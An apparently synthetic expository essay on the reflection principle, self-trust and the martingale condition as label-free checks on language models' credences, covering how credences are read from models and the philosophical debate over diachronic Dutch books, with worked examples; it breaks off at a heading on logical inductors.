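# Self-trust, reflection and martingale conditions as label-free checks on the credences of language models

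## Credences, expected future credences and how a model's beliefs are read

The reflection principle, self-trust and the martingale condition are requirements on how a reasoner's present beliefs relate to the beliefs it will hold later. They come from philosophy, mathematical logic and probability theory, and they share the idea that a reasoner who can foresee which way it will change its mind should have changed it already. None of them depends on whether the belief is true. This makes them useful for studying large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, because a researcher can test a model against them without knowing the right answers.

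### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a woman waiting for a parcel has a credence of 0.5 that it will come on Monday, 0.3 for Tuesday and 0.2 for Wednesday, and rules out everything else. Her credences sum to 1, and her credence in "Monday or Tuesday" is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the name Probabilism for the norm that credences should fit together like this.

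Her conditional credence in A given E is her credence in A on the supposition that E is true. It equals her credence that both are true divided by her credence in E. Her credence that the parcel comes on Tuesday, given that it does not come on Monday, is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. An expectation is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It need not be one of those values. If Monday is day 1, her expected wait is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 days.

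Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition should equal her old credence in it given E. She sets every possibility that E excludes to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If Monday passes with no parcel, her credence that it arrives on Monday drops to 0, while Tuesday rises to 0.6 and Wednesday to 0.4. Tuesday is still one and a half times as likely as Wednesday, because a parcel arriving on either day would not have come on Monday.

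A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match the frequencies with which the claims turn out true. If she gives 70% to each of 200 claims and about 140 turn out true, she is calibrated at that level. Researchers often grade a language model's confidence this way, which requires knowing which claims were true.

### A worked case: 0.30 and back

A doctor has a credence of 0.30 that a patient has a disease. She orders a test that misses 30% of the people who have the disease and gives a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. Before the result arrives, she can work out what her credence would be after a positive result and after a negative one.

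The test is positive if the patient is ill and the test catches it, with probability 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, or if the patient is healthy and the test gives a false alarm, with probability 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. So a positive result has probability 0.28, and her credence after one would be 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75. A negative result has probability 0.72, of which 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 comes from missed cases, so her credence after one would be 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125.

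| Result | Probability she gives it | Credence in disease afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Negative | 0.72 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| Expected future credence | | | 0.30 |

The weighted average is 0.30, the same as her starting credence in A, and the two would match whatever the numbers were. For each possible result E, her new credence in A would be her starting credence in "A and E" divided by her starting credence in E. Multiplying this by its weight, which is her starting credence in E, leaves her starting credence in "A and E". Adding these up over all the results gives her starting credence in A.

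The martingale condition makes this a requirement: current credence must equal expected future credence. (In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence of quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value.) The condition allows credences to change. The doctor knows that hers will either rise by 0.45 or fall by 0.175, and that it will probably fall, since she gives a negative result a probability of 0.72. But she cannot expect a rise or a fall on average, because the less likely change is larger and the two balance (0.28 × 0.45 and 0.72 × 0.175 both equal 0.126). The condition therefore constrains the average change, not the odds of a rise against a fall, though people often state it loosely as a ban on updates whose direction anyone could predict. Drift is the part of a change in credence that someone could have predicted from the information available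 beforehand, and the condition requires the expected drift to be zero.

The weights in the table are the doctor's own probabilities. Suppose she is wrong about the test, and it actually gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy people. Among many such patients, 30% of whom are ill, 35% would test positive, and her average credence after the test would be about 0.34. She would still be coherent by her own probabilities. But an observer who averages over real cases would see her credence rise on average, and would therefore be testing her knowledge of the evidence as well as her coherence.

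The derivation also assumes that the doctor changes her credences only in response to new evidence, but people also change theirs by thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein, who worked out in 1915 that general relativity entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory without making a new observation, whereas conditionalization, as philosophers usually read it, would have left his credence unchanged. A language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers is often in a similar position, so the doctor's case is not enough to justify applying the martingale condition to it.

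### Checks without an answer key

A label-free check tests a model's credences without using a record of which propositions are true. The simplest kind compares credences held at the same time. If someone has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in its negation, she has to change at least one of those credences, whether or not A is true. She would think it fair to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. Together the bets cost $105 and return exactly $100. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that are acceptable individually but guarantee a loss together.

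*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes the general method for testing a model without knowing the correct answers. A person finds a relation between questions that they can verify and that constrains the true answers, then checks whether the model's answers satisfy the same constraint. The paper's examples include a neural network that evaluates chess positions at a superhuman level, where no human can mark the evaluations right or wrong, and forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

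Some questions have no agreed answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested models on forecasting questions, on decisions about which papers a machine-learning conference should accept, and on opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post views they hold strongly and invite others to argue against them. The concern was that a model's reasoning might mostly reinforce its initial leaning. A single example can't settle that, because a model that grows more confident as it reasons may have found good grounds for doing so. A regular tendency to move further towards the initial leaning across many questions is much harder to justify, and researchers can detect it without deciding which answers are right.

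### Four readouts

The doctor can tell us her credence, but nothing inside a language model is labelled as a credence. Every check therefore depends on a readout, the procedure a researcher uses to obtain a credence from the model.

Researchers can read a language model's credences from the probabilities it computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a multiple-choice question, they can take the probabilities of the permitted answers and ignore the rest. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this, and because the set of answers is finite, it gets the whole distribution exactly, without sampling. For yes-or-no questions, *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding up the probability of every way of assenting to "Is it the case that p?" and dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent.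 If assent has probability 0.48, dissent 0.12, and evasive replies the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

This readout measures how a text is likely to continue. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that the probabilities belong to strings of text while credences belong to propositions, and that the division discards replies such as "possibly", which neither affirm nor deny but still express an attitude. In practice, the readout also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and measured their probabilities after different lead-in texts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked the model how confident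 it was. The ranking of the answers by confidence changed too, so no simple rescaling would remove the difference. If the surrounding text differs between the earlier and later readings in a martingale check, some of the apparent change in belief may therefore come from the measurement.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers usually can't compute the exact probability of each answer, because they would have to sum over every passage of reasoning the model might write. They estimate it by sampling instead. If 95 of 100 separate runs name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the estimate is 0.95. Keeling and Street point out that the experimenter's settings affect this estimate. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token, and another setting can cut off the less likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature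 of 1 and no cut-off, so that the frequencies follow the probabilities the model learned in training.

**Stated numbers.** A model can also be asked directly for a probability. The reply is sampled text, so the number can change between runs and with the wording of the prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most existing benchmarks for using a single prompt and assuming that other phrasings would give the same result. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Confidence that stays near the maximum hardly changes, so it could pass a martingale check while providing almost no information.

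*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single stated probability summarizes a capable model's outputs much better than a weak model's. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 different outputs from each model on each of 500 cases, in kidney-disease screening, in the party game Werewolf and in predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all the outputs. For the most capable models it largely could, and a single stated probability kept over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from the other outputs.

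Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probability leaves out information available to the model. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the relevant information available to the model, also knowing the decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, though only slightly for the strongest models. This test requires the true diagnoses, so it can validate a readout in medicine but not on questions whose answers are unknown.

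**A judge model's score.** He and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a second model, such as GPT-4o, which scored the belief expressed at each stage between 0 and 1. The score measures how confident the text sounds, which they argue is closer to what users encounter. They tried several judges and got consistent results, but the judges could still share a fault. For example, if they all rated longer arguments as more confident, the scores would rise as the reasoning grew, and the model's belief would seem to have drifted.

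A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something, often whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output. Keeling and Street accept that probes do this better than chance, but they deny that this establishes belief, because a state could correlate with truth without functioning as a belief. Yamin and colleagues note that many probes learn from examples that people have marked true or false, which brings outside information into the reading of the model. A label-free check that relied on such a probe would therefore depend on labels, if only in training the probe.

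### Expressed and internal belief

At least part of the gap between what a model expresses and what it computes can be measured. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer contain a confidence signal that stated and token-based confidence each capture only partly. But the signal predicts correctness only modestly. Given one right and one wrong answer, it is higher for the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 62% for the token-based measure and 50% for chance. On this evidence, the activations carry more information than the model's outputs about its confidence, but not about whether its answer is correct.

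Researchers disagree on how to separate a model's expressed beliefs from its internal ones. He and colleagues study "expressed" belief and leave "internal" belief as an open research problem. They count token probabilities among the scores that fail to track a model's real degree of belief. Kim and colleagues call the same kind of token distribution the model's internal belief. Readers of the text don't see this distribution, but it is still a distribution over things the model might output. Hofweber and colleagues call what their formula captures "revealed" belief and accept that the formula would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

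A language model may also have no beliefs for a readout to miss. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has none, because the standard for its internal states is how well they match the training data, not whether they are true. Further training that rewards truthfulness might change that. Keeling and Street find the evidence for credences in language models inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder leave open the philosophical question of whether models have beliefs, and treat beliefs as worth attributing when they predict behaviour. This seems the most workable basis for the checks, because a failed check can then be informative even if that question is never settled.

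They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Typically about half the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. So a credence can belong to a model together with a particular stretch of text, rather than to the model alone. A researcher who compares an earlier credence with a later one therefore has to say which text each belongs to.

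The reflection principle, proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, requires that a person's credence in A, conditional on her future credence in A being r, equal r. Logical inductors have a similar property called self-trust. They are computable processes that assign credences to logical sentences and that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. Conditional on a logical inductor's later credence in A exceeding a threshold, its present credence in A is at least about that threshold. The martingale condition requires only that the present credence equal the average of the future ones, and it does not condition on any particular future credence.

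## Van Fraassen's reflection principle and its exceptions

Van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984, in a paper called "Belief and the Will". In symbols, with P0 for a person's credences now and P1 for her credences at some later time, it is

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r

for any proposition A and any value r that she thinks her later credence might take. If she supposes that tomorrow morning she will have a credence of 0.8 in rain, then on that supposition her credence in rain tonight should also be 0.8. She treats her later self as an expert, as Briggs (2009) puts it in *Distorted Reflection*. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle in 1983. Van Fraassen did not know of it at the time, as he acknowledged in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995).

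### Reflection and the martingale condition

The martingale condition follows from the reflection principle in two steps. Suppose the person is sure that she will have some precise credence in A. By the rule of total probability, her present credence in A is the average of her credences in A on each supposition about her later credence, weighted by how probable she thinks each supposition is:

P0(A) = Σ P0(P1(A) = r) × P0(A | P1(A) = r)

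The reflection principle allows her to replace the last factor with r:

P0(A) = Σ P0(P1(A) = r) × r

The right-hand side is her expected future credence, so this is the martingale condition.

The martingale condition can hold even when reflection fails. Suppose a woman thinks that her credence in A tomorrow will be either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. She also thinks that it will tend to move in the wrong direction, so that P0(A | P1(A) = 0.8) = 0.4 and P0(A | P1(A) = 0.2) = 0.6. Her present credence in A is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and her expected future credence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The martingale condition holds exactly, although she doesn't trust her later credence and would become less confident in A if she learned that her credence was going to rise.

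Her distrust does violate the martingale condition if the condition also covers the conjunction "A is true and my credence in A tomorrow is 0.8". Assume that she will know her own credences tomorrow. Her credence in the conjunction will then be 0.8 if her credence in A is 0.8, and 0 otherwise, so her expected future credence in it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Her present credence in it is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the condition held for every conjunction of this kind, P0(A and P1(A) = r) would always equal r × P0(P1(A) = r), and dividing both sides by P0(P1(A) = r) would give the reflection principle. The martingale condition is therefore weaker than reflection only when it covers A alone.

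### The diachronic Dutch book

Goldstein and van Fraassen both defended the principle with a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 probability that her credence in A will be 0.4 tomorrow, and her credence in A today, conditional on that, is 0.6. She violates the principle, and a bookmaker can exploit this with three transactions.

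1. Today he sells her a ticket for $0.60 that returns $1 if A is true. They agree to cancel the sale if her credence in A tomorrow is anything other than 0.4. She thinks the price fair because her credence in A, on the supposition that the sale stands, is 0.6.
2. Today he also sells her a ticket for $0.10 that returns $0.20 if her credence in A tomorrow is 0.4. She thinks this fair too, since 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10.
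3. Tomorrow, if her credence in A is 0.4, he buys back the first ticket for $0.40, which by then is the price she thinks fair.

| | Her credence tomorrow is 0.4 | Her credence tomorrow is something else |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | −$0.20 | $0.00 |
| Side bet | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

She loses ten cents either way. The truth of A makes no difference, because she never holds the first ticket long enough to collect on it. Briggs shows that the loss on a $1 ticket is the probability she gives to having the later credence, multiplied by the gap between that credence and her present conditional credence. Here that is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = $0.10. If the later credence is the higher of the two, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. He could therefore also win 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = $0.20 from the woman who expects a credence of 0.2 or 0.8, even though her credence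 in A satisfies the martingale condition.

### Would she take the bets?

The argument assumes that the woman will accept the early bets even if she can foresee the later one. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, thinks this assumption is the mistake in the argument, and credits the point to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Maher's example is a man who is sure that he can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks he would be certain that he could. He thinks there is a 0.5 probability that he will drink that much tonight.

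A bookmaker offers him a bet. He wins 2 units if he has the drinks and can't drive safely, loses 2 if he has them and can, and loses 1 if he doesn't have them. The bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units by his sober credences. If he does get drunk, the bookmaker offers a second bet, in which he wins 1 unit if he can drive safely and loses 3 if he can't. He will be certain that he can, so he will accept. In every case, he loses 1 unit overall.

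But the sober man can also work out that accepting the first bet leads to a loss of 1 unit and that refusing it costs nothing, so he refuses. His refusal doesn't show that his credences differ from the ones he states. Maher compares him to someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain who turns down an even bet on rain because she would have to pay tax on her winnings.

If the bookmaker kept the second bet secret, the man might accept the first, but he would be risking a loss for the sake of a likely gain, which is not irrational. Maher also rejects the defence that rational people never expect to make choices they now think are bad. He answers that people can expect someone to drug them against their will, and that the claim just restates the reflection principle. Briggs rejects the Dutch book argument for reflection too, but not for Maher's reason, since she finds the philosopher Brian Skyrms's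 1993 reply to Levi and Maher compelling. Maher uses the same objection against the similar Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

David Christensen, another critic, questions whether a guaranteed loss shows that someone is irrational. On Briggs's account of his view, the bets exploit a disagreement between a person's credences at two times, which is no worse than a disagreement between two people. A bookmaker could also make a certain profit by betting with a married couple who disagree about A, and nobody would call either of them irrational for that. Hedden defends a general version of this idea in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different, for judging whether she is rational, from the relation between two people. He accepts that this conflicts with conditionalization as well as with reflection. Briggs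 thinks this is too much to give up, because people could not reason or plan if their beliefs from one moment to the next had no more need to fit together than the beliefs of strangers.

### Drugs, forgotten dinners and sirens

Obeying the reflection principle looks foolish in some cases, whatever the Dutch book argument shows. Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman is certain that she will take it within the hour. The reflection principle implies that she should already have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly, and so does the martingale condition, since 0.99 is the only future credence she expects. But the fact that she will take LSQ is not evidence that she can fly.

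William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. A man is eating spaghetti for dinner. He knows that he will eventually forget this meal and remember only that he has spaghetti about one evening in ten, so his later credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.10. He should not lower his credence to 0.10 now, while he is looking at the plate.

Van Fraassen replied to a version of this example in which the meal was a croissant at breakfast. He thought that a year later he should have a definite opinion about how often he had been eating croissants, but none about that particular day. He treated having no opinion as having a completely vague credence, covering the whole range from 0 to 1, which therefore can't conflict with his present certainty. This seems too convenient, because if the man knows that he has spaghetti on a tenth of evenings and remembers nothing special about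 this one, 0.10 looks like a sensible credence. Spohn (2023) instead adds a second, backward-looking principle to cover forgetting and other changes for the worse.

The principle can fail even for someone who has forgotten nothing, if she can't rule out that her memories have been lost. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take a traveller to the city of Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. If she goes through the mountains, she is certain of her route while she travels. When she arrives, her memories are accurate, but she would have the same ones if she had come by sea, so her credence that she came through the mountains drops to 0.5. She can predict this drop while she is still in the mountains, but she would be wrong to lower her credence then.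 Before the coin toss, however, her credence is 0.5 and she expects it to be 0.5 on arrival, so the martingale condition holds between those two times, though it fails between the mountain journey and her arrival.

Ulysses knows that steering towards the sirens' rocks would be a disaster. He also knows that when he hears their song he will believe that steering there leads to peace and happiness, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. This seems prudent, but he appears to violate the reflection principle, because he does not trust the belief he expects to have.

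### Van Fraassen's defence

In 1984 van Fraassen had supported the principle with a view he called voluntarism. On this view, someone who states a credence makes a commitment, much like a promise, rather than merely reporting a fact about herself. Her integrity requires her to stand behind her commitments, including future ones. If she said "I might promise to marry you, and then not do it", she would undermine any promise she made. Van Fraassen thought she would undermine her credences in the same way if she said that she might come to have a credence of 0.8 in A and that A would then be only 0.4 likely.

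Maher thinks the comparison is wrong. Someone who violates reflection doesn't endorse her later credences now, but she expects to act on them when she has them, so she doesn't expect to break a commitment. She is more like a woman who says it would be foolish of her to decide to marry a certain man. If she did promise to marry him, she might still keep the promise.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on Dutch books, which he thought tied questions about opinion too closely to a theory of decision. He argued instead from the example of a weather forecaster. At 6 p.m. the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, then updates the forecast overnight by following a manual. The manual implies that the 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive in the night. Something is clearly wrong even if nobody bets, because people use the evening forecast as the best available estimate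 of the morning one, and the forecaster's own procedures guarantee that it is too high.

From this he drew a general reflection principle, on which a person's present opinion about something must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have about it. For a single proposition, this is weaker than the martingale condition. It allows her a credence of 0.5 when her possible future credences are 0.2 and 0.8, even if she is nearly sure that hers will be 0.2. But van Fraassen counted expectations as opinions, which makes the principle much stronger. The argument uses a quantity that equals 1 − r if her later credence in A is r and A is true, −r if her later credence is r and A is false, and 0 if her later credence is anything else. At the later time she will expect this quantity to be r × (1 − r) + (1 − r) × (−r) = 0 if her credence is r, and she will know that it is 0 otherwise.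 Her only possible later expectation is 0, so her present expectation must also be 0. It follows that P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r, which is the principle of 1984.

Van Fraassen answered the counterexamples with a dilemma. Either the person will still be in control of her opinions or she won't. He imagines a scientist who rejects materialism and then discovers that belief in materialism is caused by a dietary deficiency, which he will have for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should say that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than predict his own conversion as he might predict that his hair will turn grey. If the deficiency is so strong that he can't do this, then what he says in five years' time will not express his own opinions, any more than the words of someone talking in her sleep do. The principle applies only to genuine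 opinions, so it does not apply to him in that case, or to Ulysses under the spell of the Sirens' song.

This reply works well for sleep-talkers and hypnotised people. It is less convincing for a man who has had ten drinks, because he seems to have an opinion about his driving, though a mistaken one. Van Fraassen called Maher's example unrealistic, because nobody is completely sure how drink will affect him, and alcohol sometimes makes people less confident. But the man has a reason to discount his later credence even if he only thinks that overconfidence is the more likely effect. The principle also risks becoming empty if anyone may refuse to count a distorted opinion as an opinion. Maher makes a similar complaint about Richard Jeffrey's proposal to restrict the principle to "reasonable" changes of mind. If Jeffrey means changes with a certain kind of cause, there will still be counterexamples,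 and if he means changes that the person regards as learning, nobody could ever violate the restricted principle.

### Ideal reasoners and bad choices

In a 1994 paper that Briggs discusses, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock read the principle as describing a mildly idealised person they call Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he corrects his mistakes when he notices them, and he thinks he is as likely to give the evidence too much weight as too little. His expected errors cancel out, so he satisfies the principle without believing himself infallible. Van Fraassen similarly allowed a person to think she might be overconfident or underconfident, provided that she expects to be neither on average.

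Most people know of faults in themselves that they can't correct. Briggs compares Joe to an angel who never apologises because he has made no mistakes, and whom the rest of us would be unwise to copy.

Maher moves the requirement from beliefs to choices. Suppose a bookmaker offers a woman a bet on a fair coin that wins her $1 if she is right and costs her $2 if she is wrong. With a credence of 0.5 in heads, she should decline. Someone then offers her a free and harmless drug that will make her certain how the coin will land, but she can't predict which side it will make her believe in. She can reasonably expect to be right only half the time, so taking the drug would lead her to make a bet with an expected value of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50. If the reflection principle applied to this drug, she would instead think that whatever it made her believe was true, and she should take it and collect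 the dollar.

She is right to distrust the drug, even though this violates the reflection principle, and taking it would be irrational. Maher proves a general version of this. He compares an option that may lead to a change of mind violating the principle with an option that won't. The second is at least as good if the two affect the person's prospects only by changing what she later chooses, if she would learn at least as much about the relevant facts from the second, and if neither option causes those facts or is evidence for anything it doesn't cause. So, other things being equal, she should not choose to acquire credences that she doesn't now trust.

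It is sometimes rational to do something that you expect will make you overconfident. In another of Maher's examples, a magician called Persi has a 90% chance of knowing how a coin will land, and is so persuasive that anyone who asks him will become certain that he is right. A woman who asks him will end up more confident than she now thinks she should be. But she can then bet on his answer, with a 90% chance of winning $1 and a 10% chance of losing $2, so on Maher's figures asking is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. She should ask, because the information is worth having and she can't get it without becoming slightly overconfident.

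Maher also suggests that regarding a future change of mind as learning just means satisfying the reflection principle with respect to it. This account includes learning by thought alone, without new evidence. For example, someone who doesn't know the square root of 289 can expect to learn it if she is sure that she will settle on a number after thinking for long enough, and trusts whichever number that turns out to be.

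### How reflection relates to conditionalization

Van Fraassen thought that anyone who updates by conditionalization satisfies the reflection principle, by the same averaging over possible evidence that gave the doctor an expected future credence of 0.30. He valued reflection for being the weaker requirement, because he did not believe that rational people must update only by conditionalization.

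According to Briggs, Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2007 that this argument confuses the credences a person might come to have with the credences she thinks she might come to have. Suppose a friend tells a woman, wrongly, that there is LSQ in her coffee. She now expects to become confident that she can fly, and she doesn't trust that future confidence. She therefore violates reflection, even though she will go on updating perfectly by conditionalization.

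A person can just as easily satisfy reflection while violating conditionalization. A doctor may be certain tonight that she will respond correctly to tomorrow's test result, and so trust her future credence completely. If she then ignores the result, she violates conditionalization, but her credences tonight still satisfied reflection. Maher derives conditionalization from reflection, but he defines what a person learns in terms of her earlier view of the change, so his derivation doesn't cover a change to credences that she had given no chance of ever having.

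A result about how an outsider could describe her still holds. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that one can represent a change from a person's present credences to a set of possible later ones as conditionalization in some model if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them. The model may contain evidence that she never thought about. If all we know is that her credence in A is 0.5 and will move to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, we can always invent a signal that would justify those moves. This works even for the woman who expects to lean the wrong way, as long as we leave out her opinions about her own future credences. Once we include them, the signal can't be the change in her credence, because if she learned that her credence would be 0.8, she would lower her credence in A to 0.4.

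### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs wants to keep conditionalization and reject the reflection principle, although there are Dutch book arguments for both. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) explains, David Lewis proved that an agent who updates by any rule other than conditionalization is open to a Dutch book in certain natural learning situations. His bets are very similar to the ones above, except that the side bet is on the evidence the agent might receive instead of on her own future credence.

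Briggs thinks it is crucial to distinguish incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true, but if she only believes that she holds both beliefs, she is doubting herself, which is coherent, and she may even be right. Briggs thinks that violating the reflection principle is a case of self-doubt. A person who violates it suspects that she will fail to conditionalize, and that suspicion may be sensible.

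Briggs tells the two apart by taking the bets that a person's actual credences support and asking how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which her credences would have been different. If the bets lose in every situation, she is incoherent. Suppose that the woman who bought the $0.60 ticket has a credence of 0.7 tomorrow. The bookmaker cancels the sale, she loses $0.10 on the side bet, and the third transaction never takes place. If her credence had instead been 0.4 and A had been true, the same two bets would have gained her $0.40 on the ticket and $0.10 on the side bet, leaving her $0.50 ahead. She could not actually have kept that money, because with a credence of 0.4 she would have sold the ticket back. Her loss is certain only because her credences determine both which bets she makes and which she wins. Lewis's bets against someone who violates conditionalization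 concern ordinary evidence, such as a test result. Provided that she can't be mistaken about her evidence, those bets lose whatever her credences might have been.

*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that this test sets the bar for coherence too high and classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. The paper agrees that the counterexamples to reflection are compelling, which leaves open whether Lewis's argument can survive when the similar argument for reflection fails. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a different test, modelled on logical inconsistency, on which an agent is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose money however one interprets the claims they are about. The Dutch books for the basic rules of probability pass this test, the one for reflection fails, and the paper leaves the one for conditionalization undecided.

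Van Fraassen and Briggs both compare violations of reflection to a puzzle raised by G. E. Moore. "It will rain and I don't believe that it will" may be true of someone, but she can't coherently believe it. Van Fraassen concludes that coherence requires more than having beliefs that could all be true, and that it also rules out violations of reflection. Briggs points out that there is nothing odd about supposing that it will rain and that one doesn't believe it. She takes this as a sign that the fault lies in the relation between a person and her beliefs rather than in the content of the beliefs. They agree about the structure of the case, and neither thinks that the woman about to take LSQ should start believing that she can fly, but they disagree about whether to call violations of reflection incoherent.

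### When the principle holds

Briggs replaces the original principle with a qualified reflection principle that she can prove. It applies to an agent who is certain that she will update by conditionalization, that this is the right way to update, and that the evidence she updates on will be true. The agent must also know her own credences, and her possible pieces of evidence must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. Her later credence in A can then be r only if she receives a piece of evidence conditional on which her current credence in A is r. Supposing that her later credence will be r therefore means supposing that some such piece of evidence is true. Her current credence in A is r conditional on each of these pieces, so it is also r conditional on the supposition. For example, the doctor's credence will be 0.75 only if the test is positive, so supposing that it will be 0.75 means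 supposing that the test is positive.

In an example from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should already be less confident, though many people think she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Suppose the scientist thinks there is a 0.9 probability that her credence will fall to 0.01 and a 0.1 probability that it will stay at 0.95. Her expected future credence is then about 0.10. If she is certain that she will respond correctly to true evidence, she can't reasonably have a credence of 0.95 today.

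For people who are less sure of themselves, Briggs offers a distorted reflection principle:

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence would justify. D can vary with r, and it is negative if she expects to be too cautious. In the Persi example, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that he knows how the coin landed and a 0.05 chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. Her present credence in heads, given that he will make her certain of heads, is therefore 0.95, so D is 0.05. Briggs notes that this principle follows from the rules of probability alone. Anyone with coherent credences satisfies it, so it can describe a person's distrust of her later credences but can't rule any out.

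If we average both sides of the equation over all values of r, the left side becomes P0(A) and the right side becomes the expected future credence minus the average of D. The average of D is therefore the drift the person expects in her own credence. Reflection requires every D to be zero, whereas the martingale condition for A requires only that their average be zero.

| Case | Possible later credences | Present credence, supposing each | D for each | Average D |
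|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's test | 0.75 or 0.125 | 0.75 or 0.125 | 0 or 0 | 0 |
| Persi's tip about heads | 1 or 0 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.05 or −0.05 | 0 |
| The coin-toss drug | 1 or 0 | 0.5 or 0.5 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0 |
| LSQ, with a credence of 0.001 in flying now | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| The forgotten dinner | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The coin-toss drug takes the woman from complete uncertainty to complete certainty with no gain in accuracy, but her credence in heads satisfies the martingale condition. The condition detects a foreseeable shift in one direction, as with LSQ or the dinner, but not overconfidence that is equally likely to go either way.

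The original principle therefore holds for someone who is certain that she will forget nothing, have only true evidence, update by conditionalization, and know her own credences. The spaghetti dinner shows why she must not forget, and a version of the LSQ case in which the drug makes people believe false evidence shows why the evidence must be true. The case of Persi shows why she must update by conditionalization.

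The need for self-knowledge is less obvious. Suppose a woman is about to glance at a faint dial whose pointer is at 1, 2 or 3, and she thinks each position equally likely. She can see only well enough to rule out positions more than one step from the true one. If the pointer is at 1, she learns that it is at 1 or 2. If it is at 3, she learns that it is at 2 or 3. If it is at 2, she learns nothing. She conditionalizes correctly on true evidence and forgets nothing. Her credence that the pointer is at 2 starts at 1/3 and becomes 1/2, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on where the pointer is, so her expected future credence is 4/9, which is higher than her current credence. But her credence rises only when the pointer is not at 2, so if she supposes that it will be 1/2, she should be certain that the pointer is somewhere else. When the pointer is at 1, she can't tell that it isn't at 2, so she can't tell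 whether her evidence supports a credence of 1/2 or 1/3. If she always knew what credence her evidence supported, she could work out whether the pointer was at 2.

These conditions are sufficient for the principle to hold, but not necessary. The person working out the square root of 289 has no new evidence to conditionalize on, yet she may be right to trust the number she will arrive at.

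## Self-trust in logical inductors

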